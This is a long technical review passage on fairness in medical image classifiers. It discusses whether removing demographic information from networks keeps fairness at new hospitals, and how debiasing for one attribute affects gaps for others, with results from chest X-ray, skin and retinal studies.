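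Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests, because they considered five repetitions too few to make them reliable. The outside datasets are also small. PAD-UFES-20, for example, has only 148 benign lesions from men. The researchers also tuned the learning rate and other settings for the ordinary network and reused them for the other two, so the adversarial network might have done better with its own settings, on the source data and possibly on the outside data too.

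## Whether removing demographic information makes fairness carry over

In the model selection tests of Yang and colleagues, networks whose representations held less demographic information tended to have smaller gaps at new hospitals. This suggests a simple remedy, which is to train networks that hold no such information at all. The argument for it has five steps:

1. Networks trained to detect disease encode patients' age, sex and race.
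2. They use this information to make diagnoses.
3. This use causes gaps between subgroups.
4. The link between demographics and disease differs between hospitals, so what the network learned at the source misleads it at the target.
5. A network without the information would therefore stay fair.

The evidence for the first step is strong. The next three hold only in some cases. The conclusion doesn't follow even when all four hold, because completely removing the information can itself create a gap.

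### What networks encode

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, even with low-quality or partial images. Radiologists don't appear to be able to identify race from these scans, and nobody has fully worked out which features the networks use.

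Networks trained only to detect disease also learn demographic information. Gichoya and colleagues froze a disease network, trained a new last layer on it, and could predict race even when race and disease were only weakly correlated. Yang and colleagues got similar results for age, sex and race in several kinds of medical image. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, on 480 images. The model's representation contained more information about the patients' demographics than the radiologists could see.

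Some of the demographic information in medical images may come from how a hospital takes them. Lotter found in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) that X-ray settings affect how networks recognize race, and that correcting for these settings reduces underdiagnosis bias. Developers may therefore be able to shrink some racial gaps without removing information about race.

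### Encoding without use

A network can encode an attribute without using it. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the last layer diagnoses disease from their sum. The sum has the same distribution in women and men, but the difference x₁ − x₂ is usually positive for women and negative for men. A new last layer can predict sex from this difference, even though the diagnosis does not depend on it.

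Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* to show that the frozen-network test can't establish that a model uses the demographic information it encodes. The worry is that the model's outputs for disease and sex may be related, so that predicting disease also partly predicts sex. But a new last layer would predict sex well whether or not the outputs are related.

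They also examined how much of the gap between racial groups comes from differences between the groups' test patients. In CheXpert, 33% of Black patients' images show an effusion, compared with 41% of white patients' images, and the Black patients are several years younger on average. When they redrew the test sets to correct for such differences, part of the gaps in true- and false-positive rates disappeared, and that part can't be evidence that the networks use race to make diagnoses.

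### Testing whether encoding causes the gap

Researchers can test whether encoding a demographic attribute causes a fairness gap by changing how strongly a network encodes it and measuring whether the gap changes. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) do this by giving the disease network a second output that predicts the attribute. During training, they multiply this output's effect on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor strengthens the network's encoding of the attribute, and a negative factor weakens it.

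They trained 125 networks to detect effusion in the NIH images, five for each of 25 factors. They measured how well each frozen network predicted age, and how much its true- and false-positive rates varied with age. They repeated the procedure on altered versions of the data and on two other tasks. In the table, a positive correlation means networks with stronger encoding were less fair.

| Task and attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
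|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | NIH, unaltered | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | NIH, ill patients 11 years older on average | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, age | NIH, ages balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Cardiomegaly, race | CheXpert | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Skin photographs | 0.18 | 0.075 |

How strongly a network encoded age poorly predicted its fairness across datasets. Among effusion networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data, and by 47% after training on the data in which ill patients were older. The networks encoded age about equally well in both cases, but age helped predict the diagnosis only in the second dataset.

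For cardiomegaly, some networks that encoded race less strongly had smaller fairness gaps than ordinary networks and the same overall AUROC. For effusion in the unaltered data, reducing the encoding of race improved fairness slightly but lowered overall performance.

The acne result is less clear. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than those with other conditions, and the networks missed acne far more often in older patients. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut doesn't explain this gap, because the correlation is not statistically significant. But it is almost as large as the 0.22 they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and the main difference is that only the effusion correlation is significant at the 5% level.

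Wang and colleagues reduced demographic encoding without using demographic labels. They augmented the training images by rotating, stretching, shrinking and distorting them. Averaged over ten findings, the gap in error rates fell from 20.8 to 17.9 percentage points by age, from 5.5 to 5.2 by race and from 2.7 to 2.1 by sex. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty. For example, the 95% interval for the original age gap runs from −6.0 to 47.6 points. The AUROC gaps by age and sex grew slightly.

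The results for race and sex also fit poorly with the idea that augmentation improved fairness by reducing how much demographic information the networks encoded. Augmentation lowered the AUROC for predicting race from the images by 17%, and for predicting sex by only 0.6%. Yet the error-rate gap shrank by only 5% for race and by 22% for sex. Augmentation may have helped in another way, such as by making the networks less sensitive to how the patient was positioned.

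### Why it matters how easily a network can tell subgroups apart

A network can only use an attribute that it can recognize in the image. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to predict patients' subgroups from images to measure how recognizable they are, or their *subgroup separability*. For sex, AUROC was 0.64 in retinal images, 0.72 in skin images and up to 0.99 in chest X-rays. For age and race, AUROCs in chest X-rays were also above 0.9.

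Separability determines who suffers when the training labels are wrong for one subgroup. For an image *x*, the probability of a positive label is an average over the subgroups the patient might belong to:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\,P(a \mid x).$$

Suppose subgroups A and B have the same number of ill patients, but the training labels wrongly mark a quarter of those in B as healthy. Given an image that clearly shows the disease, a network that can tell the subgroups apart learns to predict a 100% probability of disease for patients in A and 75% for those in B. If it can't tell them apart, it learns to predict 87.5% for everyone. The prediction is then too low by the same amount in both subgroups, so comparing them doesn't reveal the labeling error.

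Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker mislabelled 25% of the ill patients in one subgroup, for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any combination with a separability (how well a network can distinguish the subgroups in images) below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled subgroup tended to lose more accuracy as separability rose, while the other subgroup lost little. Removing demographic information is therefore more likely to help with chest X-rays than with retinal images, in which networks can barely recognize a patient's sex.

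Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, use a related measure to predict whether the mix of training patients affects performance on a subgroup. They compare representations of patients with the same diagnosis in two subgroups, rather than testing how well a network can predict the subgroup from the image. Their measure is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of representations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

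They prove that if this distance is at most ε for each diagnosis, then changing the training mix affects accuracy in subgroup *a* by at most

$$|\Delta \text{Acc}_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\Delta \text{Acc}|,$$

where ΔAcc is the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy stays the same, for example, accuracy in either subgroup can change by at most 10 points. The proof assumes that only the last layer is trained on the new mix.

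Researchers retrained the last layer of existing networks on eleven mixtures of data, in which one subgroup made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the total. A network for detecting effusion in MIMIC-CXR did equally well on older patients whether or not the mixture included any. A skin lesion network was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the mixture left that source out. Performance tended to vary most with the mixture for the subgroups with the most distinct representations.

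The small effect in the last-layer test doesn't mean that developers can do without a subgroup's images altogether. The networks had already been trained on both subgroups before Alloula and colleagues retrained the last layer. When they trained whole networks on each mixture, the effects were up to ten times as large. The last-layer result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Larrazabal and colleagues that networks trained on one sex do worse on the other.

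Alloula and colleagues found that technical attributes often mattered more than demographic ones. In two large chest X-ray models, balancing the training data by imaging view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race did little. Like Lotter's result, this suggests that developers should check imaging conditions before they try to remove information about race or sex. However, Alloula and colleagues did not test how well fairness carries over to a new hospital.

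### Whether the information misleads at another hospital

If only disease frequency differs between two hospitals, a network's scores lose their calibration, but its equalized odds gap stays the same. A gap that developers closed at one hospital can therefore reopen at the other only if the images, labels or threshold also change. For example, a network that identifies race partly from acquisition settings may misclassify patients at a hospital with different settings, and a correction that depended on those settings would then fail. This is a plausible explanation for some lost fairness gains, but the studies of encoding described here didn't test it.

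### When removal can improve performance

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removing demographic information can't improve performance on source data. They divide an image's features into X_Z, which the disease causes, and X_A, which the sensitive attribute causes. In a skin photograph, these could be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if X_A adds nothing to the prediction of the label *Y* once the prediction takes X_Z into account:

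$$Y \perp X_A \mid X_Z.$$

Removing X_A has an effect only if ordinary training would have encoded it, and a well-trained network encodes X_A only if it helps predict the label, meaning the training data are biased. For removal to be harmless, X_A must not help predict the label in the test data, meaning the test data are unbiased. Removal therefore can't both have an effect and be harmless if the training and test patients come from the same distribution.

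The proof covers the information available for diagnosis but not the size of a fairness gap, so it is compatible with Yang and colleagues' success in closing gaps within MIMIC-CXR. It also assumes that ordinary training ignores useless features. A network with too little training data may not ignore them, and removing demographic information could then help by limiting what the network can learn.

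Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images to test when removing demographic information helps on different data. They treated the original datasets as unbiased, then altered one subgroup's training data by reducing the sharpness of half of its ill patients' images, dropping half of its ill patients, or labelling half of them as healthy. They compared ordinary training with adversarial removal on unaltered test data.

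Removing demographic information helped the altered subgroup when its images were less sharp and the subgroups were easy to tell apart. It helped little when ill patients were missing or mislabelled. Where the subgroups were hard to tell apart, removal made accuracy much worse for both, probably because the network lost signs of disease along with the demographic information. A class-conditional version of the method showed the same trends.

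These experiments test removal under favourable conditions, because the researchers knew the test data would not contain the bias. A developer rarely knows this about a new hospital, which may share the source's bias or have a different one.

### Two kinds of invariance under a change in disease frequency

The effect of removing demographic information also depends on which distributions the method tries to make equal. DANN aims for the same distribution of representations in every subgroup (*marginal* invariance), which leads to demographic parity. CDANN aims for the same distribution across subgroups among patients with the same diagnosis (*class-conditional* invariance), which leads to equalized odds. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) examine the consequences of this difference in theory and in experiments.

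Marginal invariance forces errors on the network when disease frequency differs between subgroups. If the network flags the same share *f* of both subgroups, the error rate in each is at least the distance between *f* and the share of patients who are ill. For two subgroups with prevalences π₀ and π₁, the error rates e₀ and e₁ therefore satisfy

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|.$$

If prevalence is 40% in one subgroup and 20% in the other, the two subgroups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. All of that error could fall on one subgroup.

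The distribution of representations in a subgroup, like the share of patients flagged, depends on how many of its patients are ill, so a change in disease frequency generally breaks marginal invariance. Class-conditional invariance still holds, because it only requires representations to match across subgroups among patients with the same disease status.

Parikh and colleagues tested whether removing demographic information from a network's representation makes fairness carry over to data with different outcome frequencies. They used five datasets about income, occupation, crime, credit and reoffending. Their method estimates the distribution of the representation in each subgroup and trains the network to bring these distributions together, either overall (marginal) or within each outcome class (class-conditional). The training data had equal outcome frequencies in both subgroups. As the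 frequencies in the test data became more unequal, the demographic parity gap of the marginal networks grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized odds gap of the class-conditional networks went from 0.05 to 0.03.

The researchers created this shift by removing people from the data, so the test doesn't show that class-conditional training protects against other changes. An ordinary classifier's equalized odds gap would also stay the same under such a shift. The benefit of class-conditional training is that the gap should be smaller to begin with.

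Whether it does so reliably is less certain. In another test, the researchers took the subgroup with fewer positive cases and removed half of those cases from both the training and test data. In the main results, class-conditional training reduced the equalized odds gap on four of the five datasets, and AUROC fell by at most 0.03. Marginal training increased the gap on four of the five and lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19.

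But the results for individual training runs in the appendix don't match these averages. For the income data, the main results show an equalized odds gap of 0.08 after class-conditional training, while the three individual runs have gaps of 0.41 to 0.48. Ordinary training had a gap of 0.28. The AUROCs also differ, so the appendix may list networks with other settings. If the appendix figures are correct, class-conditional training made fairness worse on the income data.

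### Chest X-rays: reducing and removing

Parikh and colleagues also trained networks to detect cardiomegaly and edema (fluid in the lungs) in CheXpert images, with sex as the attribute. They removed half of the images of women with the disease, so 20.5% of women's test images and 30.9% of men's showed edema. The table gives averages over three runs, with gaps in percentage points. The calibration gap is the difference between women and men in how far the average score is from the actual disease frequency.

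| Training | Predicting sex (AUROC), edema | Equalized odds gap, edema | Calibration gap, edema | Equalized odds gap, cardiomegaly | Calibration gap, cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 0.98 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Marginal, moderate | 0.63 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Marginal, strong | 0.62 | 4.8 | 10.1 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Class-conditional, moderate | 0.61 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
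| Class-conditional, strong | 0.60 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 |

Every method in the table, including marginal training, reduced the equalized odds gap and lowered AUROC by less than 0.01, but calibration became much less equal between the sexes. No method removed the information about sex completely, since the AUROC for predicting sex stayed above 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The amount that remained did not determine fairness. The four debiased edema networks encoded sex about equally, but their equalized odds gaps ranged from 1.6 to 4.8 points.

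Moderate marginal training produced a smaller equalized odds gap than strong marginal training on both tasks. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier successes with such methods came from removing only some of the demographic information. On this account, partial removal acts as *regularization*, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. But regularization usually improves performance on new patients, and AUROC did not rise here.

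The shares of patients flagged suggest a simpler explanation. The strong class-conditional edema networks had nearly equal error rates, and the shares of men and women they flagged differed by 5.4 points, as one would expect when more of the men are ill. The difference was 14.7 points for ordinary networks, 7.0 for moderate marginal ones and less than one point for strong marginal ones. Ordinary training therefore seems to give women scores that are too low for equal error rates, and strong marginal training scores that are too high. Parikh and colleagues report only the absolute size of each gap, so this reversal from too low to too high is an inference from these figures.

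This could reconcile their results with those of Yang and colleagues. If ordinary chest X-ray networks rely too heavily on demographic information, a network that encodes less of it may well be fairer at a new hospital. A network that encodes none wouldn't necessarily be fairer still. DANN had the smallest average gap at new hospitals, but methods like it rarely remove all demographic information in practice. The two studies together can't settle the question, because Parikh and colleagues tested their X-ray networks only on CheXpert, with the same disease frequencies as in training.

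They advise reducing demographic encoding to the lowest level that still allows accurate, robust and fair predictions. As the edema results show, a developer can't find this level by measuring the encoding alone. Finding it requires comparing error rates and calibration at several strengths of removal, and the best strength at one hospital may not be the best at another.

### When the attribute is medically relevant

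Some diseases are more common in one subgroup. Brown and colleagues cite breast cancer in women, melanoma in people with lighter skin, and keloid scars in people with darker skin. A network that ignores these differences loses useful information, but one that relies on them too heavily will miss patients who don't fit the pattern, such as men with breast cancer.

Suppose a disease affects 20% of subgroup A and 2% of an equally large subgroup B, and a certain mark on the image is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the mark has a 50% risk in A and a 7.5% risk in B. A network that can't distinguish the subgroups would give patients with the mark a score of 33% in both.

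If the network flags patients with a score above 30%, the version that uses the attribute flags patients with the mark in A but not in B, so it misses every ill patient in B who has the mark. The version without the attribute would find these patients, but more than nine in ten of the patients it flags in B would be healthy. Which version is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary follow-up test.

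Whether the scores stay correct at a new hospital depends on the cause of the difference, which cannot be determined from the source data. If the cause is biological, the 50% and 7.5% scores will probably remain correct. If the cause is unequal access to the source clinic, the 7.5% score will be too low at hospitals where ill patients in B can get care more easily.

Class-conditional invariance allows disease frequency to differ between subgroups, but it can hide differences in disease severity. Parikh and colleagues describe a case in which ill patients in one subgroup tend to have more advanced disease than those in the other. To match the two subgroups' distributions, the network has to represent some patients with different severities the same way. If another hospital diagnoses one of the subgroups earlier, that subgroup's images of ill patients will differ from those at the source, and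 the equal error rates may not carry over.

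## Whether debiasing for one attribute helps another

Developers who reduce a classifier's sex bias usually check the result by sex alone. But the correction also changes the classifier's predictions for older and younger patients, and the performance gap between these age groups may shrink, stay the same or grow.

### Why the side effect can go either way

Resampling a training set to balance sex can also change its age mix. Suppose the set has 200 images of women and 800 of men, and a quarter of the men are over 60. A developer draws the women's images more often until each sex supplies half of the training data. This raises the share of images from people over 60 if more than a quarter of the women are over 60, and lowers it if fewer are.

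| Share of women over 60 | Share of all training data over 60, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5% | 21% | 15% |

If the women's share rises from *p* to *q*, and *w* and *m* are the shares of women and men over 60, then the share of older patients changes by

$$(q-p)(w-m).$$

In the first row this is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 points, and the correction for sex also balances the ages. In the last row the correction makes older patients, already a minority, even rarer. The change in age mix will hardly matter if the network can't distinguish older patients from younger ones.

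In *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (2024), Raumanns and colleagues warn that splitting skin lesion data by one attribute can unbalance the others, so an apparent sex difference may come from an attribute that nobody considered. To guard against this, they kept ages balanced in all seven of their mixes of male and female patients.

Gaps for two attributes can also have a common cause. Suppose a network treats a pacemaker as a sign of disease, and pacemakers are more common in men and in older patients. Training the network not to rely on pacemakers could shrink both the sex gap and the age gap.

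Debiasing for one attribute can create a gap in another even when the data are balanced. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of ill women and 20% of ill men at every age, with equal numbers of ill patients in all four combinations of sex and age. Further training lowers the miss rate for younger women to 10% but leaves it at 30% for older women. The miss rate is now 20% for both sexes, but the classifier misses 15% of ill younger patients and 25% of ill older ones, an age gap that did not exist before. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), a paper on language models, cites research that attributes such trade-offs to the flexible decision boundaries of deep networks. It also cites a finding that the side effect depends on the debiasing method and, most of all, on how the attributes correlate.

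### A gap that neither attribute shows

The following invented figures show how many ill patients a classifier misses.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or under | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| Over 60 | 60 of 400 (15%) | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 280 of 1,400 (20%) |
| All ages | 90 of 450 (20%) | 280 of 1,400 (20%) | 370 of 1,850 (20%) |

The classifier misses 20% of ill patients in each sex and each age group, but 60% of ill younger women. A method that equalizes miss rates by sex, by age, or by each in turn would not correct this, because those rates are already equal. Younger women make up under 3% of the ill patients, so their results barely affect any of the totals.

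### How often a correction harms other attributes

Outside medical imaging, improving fairness for one attribute often reduces it for attributes the method did not consider. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* tested 11 methods and found this in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3%. Handling several attributes together reduced accuracy about as much as handling one, although the effect on the F1 score was about twice as large.

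*Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* (2025), which includes a sepsis prediction task, also found that optimizing fairness for one attribute can widen gaps for others. Correcting for race and sex one after the other favoured whichever attribute was corrected first. Correcting for both at once gave more even results but slightly lowered AUROC in some cases.

The evidence from medical images is more mixed. In *Muffin*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to distinguish eight skin diseases and compared their accuracy by patient age and lesion site. They report that rebalancing the data or changing the loss function to improve fairness for one attribute made it worse for the other. In their main example, fairness improved by 21.05% for age and worsened by 1.85% for site.

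These percentages match changes in one network's unfairness scores, which fell from 0.38 to 0.30 for age and rose from 0.54 to 0.55 for site. The harm in this example is therefore the smallest change visible in scores given to two decimals. Site is also a property of the lesion, so the example doesn't show harm to another demographic group.

Sheng and colleagues' own method keeps existing networks unchanged and trains a small network to choose between their answers when they disagree. Starting from the same network, it improved the scores for age and site by 26.32% and 20.37%, and accuracy by 5.58 points.

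### Report-writing models debiased for one attribute or three

The most direct comparison comes from vision-language models that write radiology reports, not from classifiers. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, trained such a model on MIMIC-CXR with a penalty on mutual information, a measure of how much the model's internal representation reveals about the patient's race, age or gender. They trained one version for each attribute and one for all three. Their main score divides the average quality of the reports, *M*, by the gap in quality between the best- and worst-served subgroups, ΔM, plus one:

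$$\text{equity-scaled score} = \frac{M}{1+\Delta M}.$$

Debiasing for one attribute usually raised the scores for the other two. Compared with LLaVA-Rad, a similar model without debiasing, 19 of the 24 scores for untargeted attributes went up, and a table caption in the paper mentions "beneficial spillover". The clearest harm came from targeting age, which lowered three of the four scores for gender. Targeting all three attributes raised nine of the 12 scores. These results only partly support the paper's claim that targeting one attribute typically improved its own score and lowered the other two, while targeting all three improved all of them.

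A score can also fall when the gap has hardly changed. On BLEU-1, which measures how many words a generated report shares with the radiologist's, the version for all three attributes had a lower gender score than LLaVA-Rad (24.9 against 28.1). The gender gap grew only from 0.36 to 0.40 points, and most of the drop occurred because overall quality fell from 38.2 to 34.9.

Bhosale and colleagues also measured gaps while holding the other attributes fixed, for example by comparing age groups only among patients of the same race and gender. Each cell below gives the gap on two measures of clinical accuracy, RadGraph-F1 and GREEN.

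| Attribute targeted | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-Rad) | 3.59 / 6.30 | 10.38 / 17.28 | 1.17 / 3.54 |
| Race | 2.98 / 4.59 | 9.06 / 16.88 | 1.41 / 1.84 |
| Age | 4.12 / 6.37 | 8.17 / 14.88 | 1.61 / 3.03 |
| Gender | 2.89 / 6.01 | 9.29 / 16.04 | 1.18 / 1.81 |
| All three | 3.26 / 4.78 | 7.33 / 12.89 | 1.08 / 2.74 |

Eight of the 12 gaps for untargeted attributes shrank and four grew, three of them when the researchers targeted age. Targeting all three attributes reduced every gap. The researchers think the untargeted gaps shrank because the attributes are correlated in MIMIC-CXR, where the age mix differs by sex and race.

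Many of these differences are small, and some of the subgroups are small too. One analysis of 2,000 test reports included only 51 from Hispanic patients and 87 from the youngest age group. The results are therefore better evidence that side effects occur in both directions than of how large they are.

### Training classifiers on several attributes at once

In *On Fairness of Medical Image Classification with Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested debiasing for race, sex and age together in classifiers that detect effusion in CheXpert images. They divided patients into two categories for each attribute. Their method, FCRO, first trains a separate network to predict all three attributes and finds the three directions in its representation that carry most of this information. It then trains the disease network with a penalty for any overlap between that network's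 representation and those directions. A second penalty reduces correlations between the individual features of the two networks.

Effusion was almost equally common in both sexes and both racial categories, so the researchers removed patients until its frequency differed by about 12 percentage points between groups defined by race, sex or age. The table gives the largest difference between subgroups in true-positive or true-negative rates, in percentage points, averaged over five runs. Every debiasing method used all three attributes.

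| Method | AUROC | Race | Sex | Age | All eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 0.863 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 3.8 | 22.4 |
| GroupDRO | 0.854 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 5.1 | 18.7 |
| Adversarial | 0.854 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| FCRO | 0.858 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 10.7 |

FCRO and adversarial training reduced the gaps for race, sex and age. GroupDRO reduced the race and sex gaps but increased the age gap, even though age was one of the attributes used to define its groups. Lowering the loss for the worst-performing combination of attributes doesn't guarantee a smaller gap for each attribute.

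FCRO still left a gap of 10.7 points between combined subgroups, more than three times its largest gap for any single attribute. Some increase is expected with eight groups instead of two. Deng and colleagues also trained on single attributes and pairs. When trained on a single attribute, all methods did better than ERM, and FCRO gained most from combinations such as sex and age, but the paper shows these results only in a chart.

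A newer method is fairer than ERM even without the artificial differences in disease frequency. In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) compared the same kind of eight subgroups on four CheXpert tasks. Their method reduced the average equalized-odds gap from 15.4% to 10.9%, while AUROC fell from 83.8% to 83.4%. The method splits the representation into a disease part and a demographic part, and reduces the correlation between them among patients with the same diagnosis. It also brings together the disease representations of patients from different subgroups who have the same diagnosis and similar images.

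Two of the other methods they tested, DANN (15.7%) and FairREAD (19.4%), had larger gaps than ERM. DANN had removed little of the information about patients' sex, since a new classifier could still predict sex from its representation with 86.0% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for ERM. Its larger gap is therefore weak evidence of what happens when adversarial training does remove that information, as it may have done in Deng and colleagues' experiment.

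Training can address several attributes at once without combining them into subgroups. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares all age, race and sex groups in each batch of images. The method finds the group whose ill patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then adds a penalty if ill patients in the first group score too low, or healthy patients in the second score too high, compared with patients who have the opposite diagnosis. On MIMIC-CXR, this roughly halved the equalized-odds disparities by age (from 0.335 to 0.153), race (0.316 to 0.174) and sex (0.112 to 0.054). The five other methods tested also reduced all three disparities.

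On a smaller set of 3,300 retinal scans, the effect of reducing racial disparity on disparity by sex depended on the measure. FairBatch, which adjusts the mix of patients in each batch, reduced the disparity by race from 0.398 to 0.320. On the same measure, the disparity by sex fell slightly, from 0.261 to 0.253. But a second measure for sex, the worst group's true-positive and true-negative rates as a fraction of the best group's, worsened from 0.912 to 0.856. The first measure uses false-positive rates instead of true-negative rates, and the same gap between groups can affect the two very differently. If 2% of healthy women and 4% of healthy men get a false alarm, the ratio of false-positive rates is 0.5 but the ratio of true-negative rates is 0.98.

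### Choosing which subgroups to correct

Grouping patients by something other than sex may be the best way to close a performance gap between the sexes. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex didn't help. Later research found that chest drains and ECG wires, which the classifier used as signs of disease, appeared at different rates in men's and women's images. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the classifier performed equally well for both sexes.

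Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation with CheXpert images, using effusion as the diagnosis and a pacemaker as the misleading cue. The cue agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of training images of one sex and 80% of the other, but in only half of the test images of each sex. They built similar versions of datasets of handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments. The table shows accuracy across the subgroups that had the original disparity (the two sexes, in the X-ray version) after GroupDRO or resampling with different groupings.

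| Grouping used for debiasing | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Attribute with the disparity | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Cue and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Cue, diagnosis and attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Grouping by sex fails because both sexes were already equally common, so giving them equal weight leaves the cue and the diagnosis in agreement in 87.5% of images. Grouping by cue and diagnosis gives the rare images in which the two disagree as much weight as the others, so the cue no longer predicts the disease. But four in five of those rare images come from one sex, so giving them more weight creates a new imbalance, which is why adding sex to the grouping helps further.

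The increase from 6.4 to 7.2 points is well within the variation between runs, so it isn't strong evidence that grouping by the affected attribute widens the gap, but it does show that the grouping failed to narrow the gap. The figures appear to be averages over all four datasets. Ordinary training left a gap of 19.4 points on the digits, 5.2 on the X-rays and less than one on each of the other two, so the digits account for most of the average. The underlying problem was still severe on the X-rays, where ordinary training reached 89.8% accuracy on validation images that contained the misleading cue and 65.9% on the test images.

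Splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference in these experiments, but it did for skin tone. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) measured the gaps between skin-tone groups for ordinary classifiers on two datasets with four types of network, first using three groups and then six. Every gap was wider with six groups. On average, the gap in true-positive rates grew from 20.9 to 28.6 points and the gap in false-positive rates from 13.6 to 21.8 points.

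On one dataset, splitting broad groups into narrower ones widened the gap in F1 scores by 33 to 42 points, with the same classifiers. As with wide and narrow age bands, a broad group averages out the differences between its parts, so splitting it cannot shrink the gap. Some of the groups were also so small that a few errors could change their results considerably.

Finer groups also made debiasing less reliable. When Paxton and colleagues reweighted the training data by six skin-tone groups, the gaps in true-positive rates and equalized odds widened for two of the four networks. Alloula and colleagues may not have seen this problem because they mostly split groups at random, which produces subgroups of similar size and make-up. Paxton and colleagues propose measuring skin tone on a continuous scale and giving an image more weight when the network is less accurate for patients with the same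 diagnosis and a similar skin tone. This gave steadier results for three of the networks, but not for MobileNetV2.

### Debiasing without attribute labels

A method that doesn't target a recorded attribute isn't designed to favour one over another. SWAD, for example, doesn't use attributes in its training loss. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) replaces the last layer of a chest X-ray network with an ensemble of decision trees, and reports better subgroup fairness with equal or better overall performance. *Achieve Fairness without Demographics for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (Chiu, 2024) argues that a model made fair for one attribute remains unfair for others, and that privacy concerns make it impractical to train on many attributes. Its method separates disease features from other features without demographic labels, and improved fairness on two skin image datasets.

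Queiroz, Anjos and Berton (2024), in *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography*, try to recover the missing groups from the images. They pass X-rays through a *foundation model*, a large network pretrained on many images, cluster its representations, and draw the same number of images from each cluster to get a more balanced dataset. The clusters often separated the sexes. In CheXpert, which was part of the model's pretraining data, women made up 2.2% of one cluster and 97.9% of another.

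In a random sample from CheXpert, the shares of women and men differed by 9.16 percentage points. Sampling by cluster reduced the difference to 4.72 points. On NIH images, which the model had not seen in pretraining, sampling by cluster reduced it from 6.4 points to 0.24. The method worked less well for age, especially on the NIH images, where no cluster represented patients over 70.

Queiroz and colleagues describe these results as a step towards fairness that holds on new data, but the figures only measure the mix of patients in a sample. The researchers did not train a disease classifier on the balanced data, so it is unknown whether its error rates would have been more equal. The pacemaker experiment shows that balancing the mix of patients can leave the cause of a gap in place.

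### A new hospital and a new attribute at once

No study found so far has debiased a medical image classifier for one attribute and then measured the gap between groups defined by a different attribute at another hospital. Experiments usually use the same attribute for debiasing and testing. For example, in *Toward Robust Medical Fairness*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained models on CheXpert with either sex or race as the attribute and tested them on MIMIC-CXR with the same attribute. Their tests across skin image datasets used only sex.

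Missing labels are another obstacle. Four of the six main chest X-ray datasets have no race labels, and for the other two, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, Xia and colleagues had to take them from separate sources.

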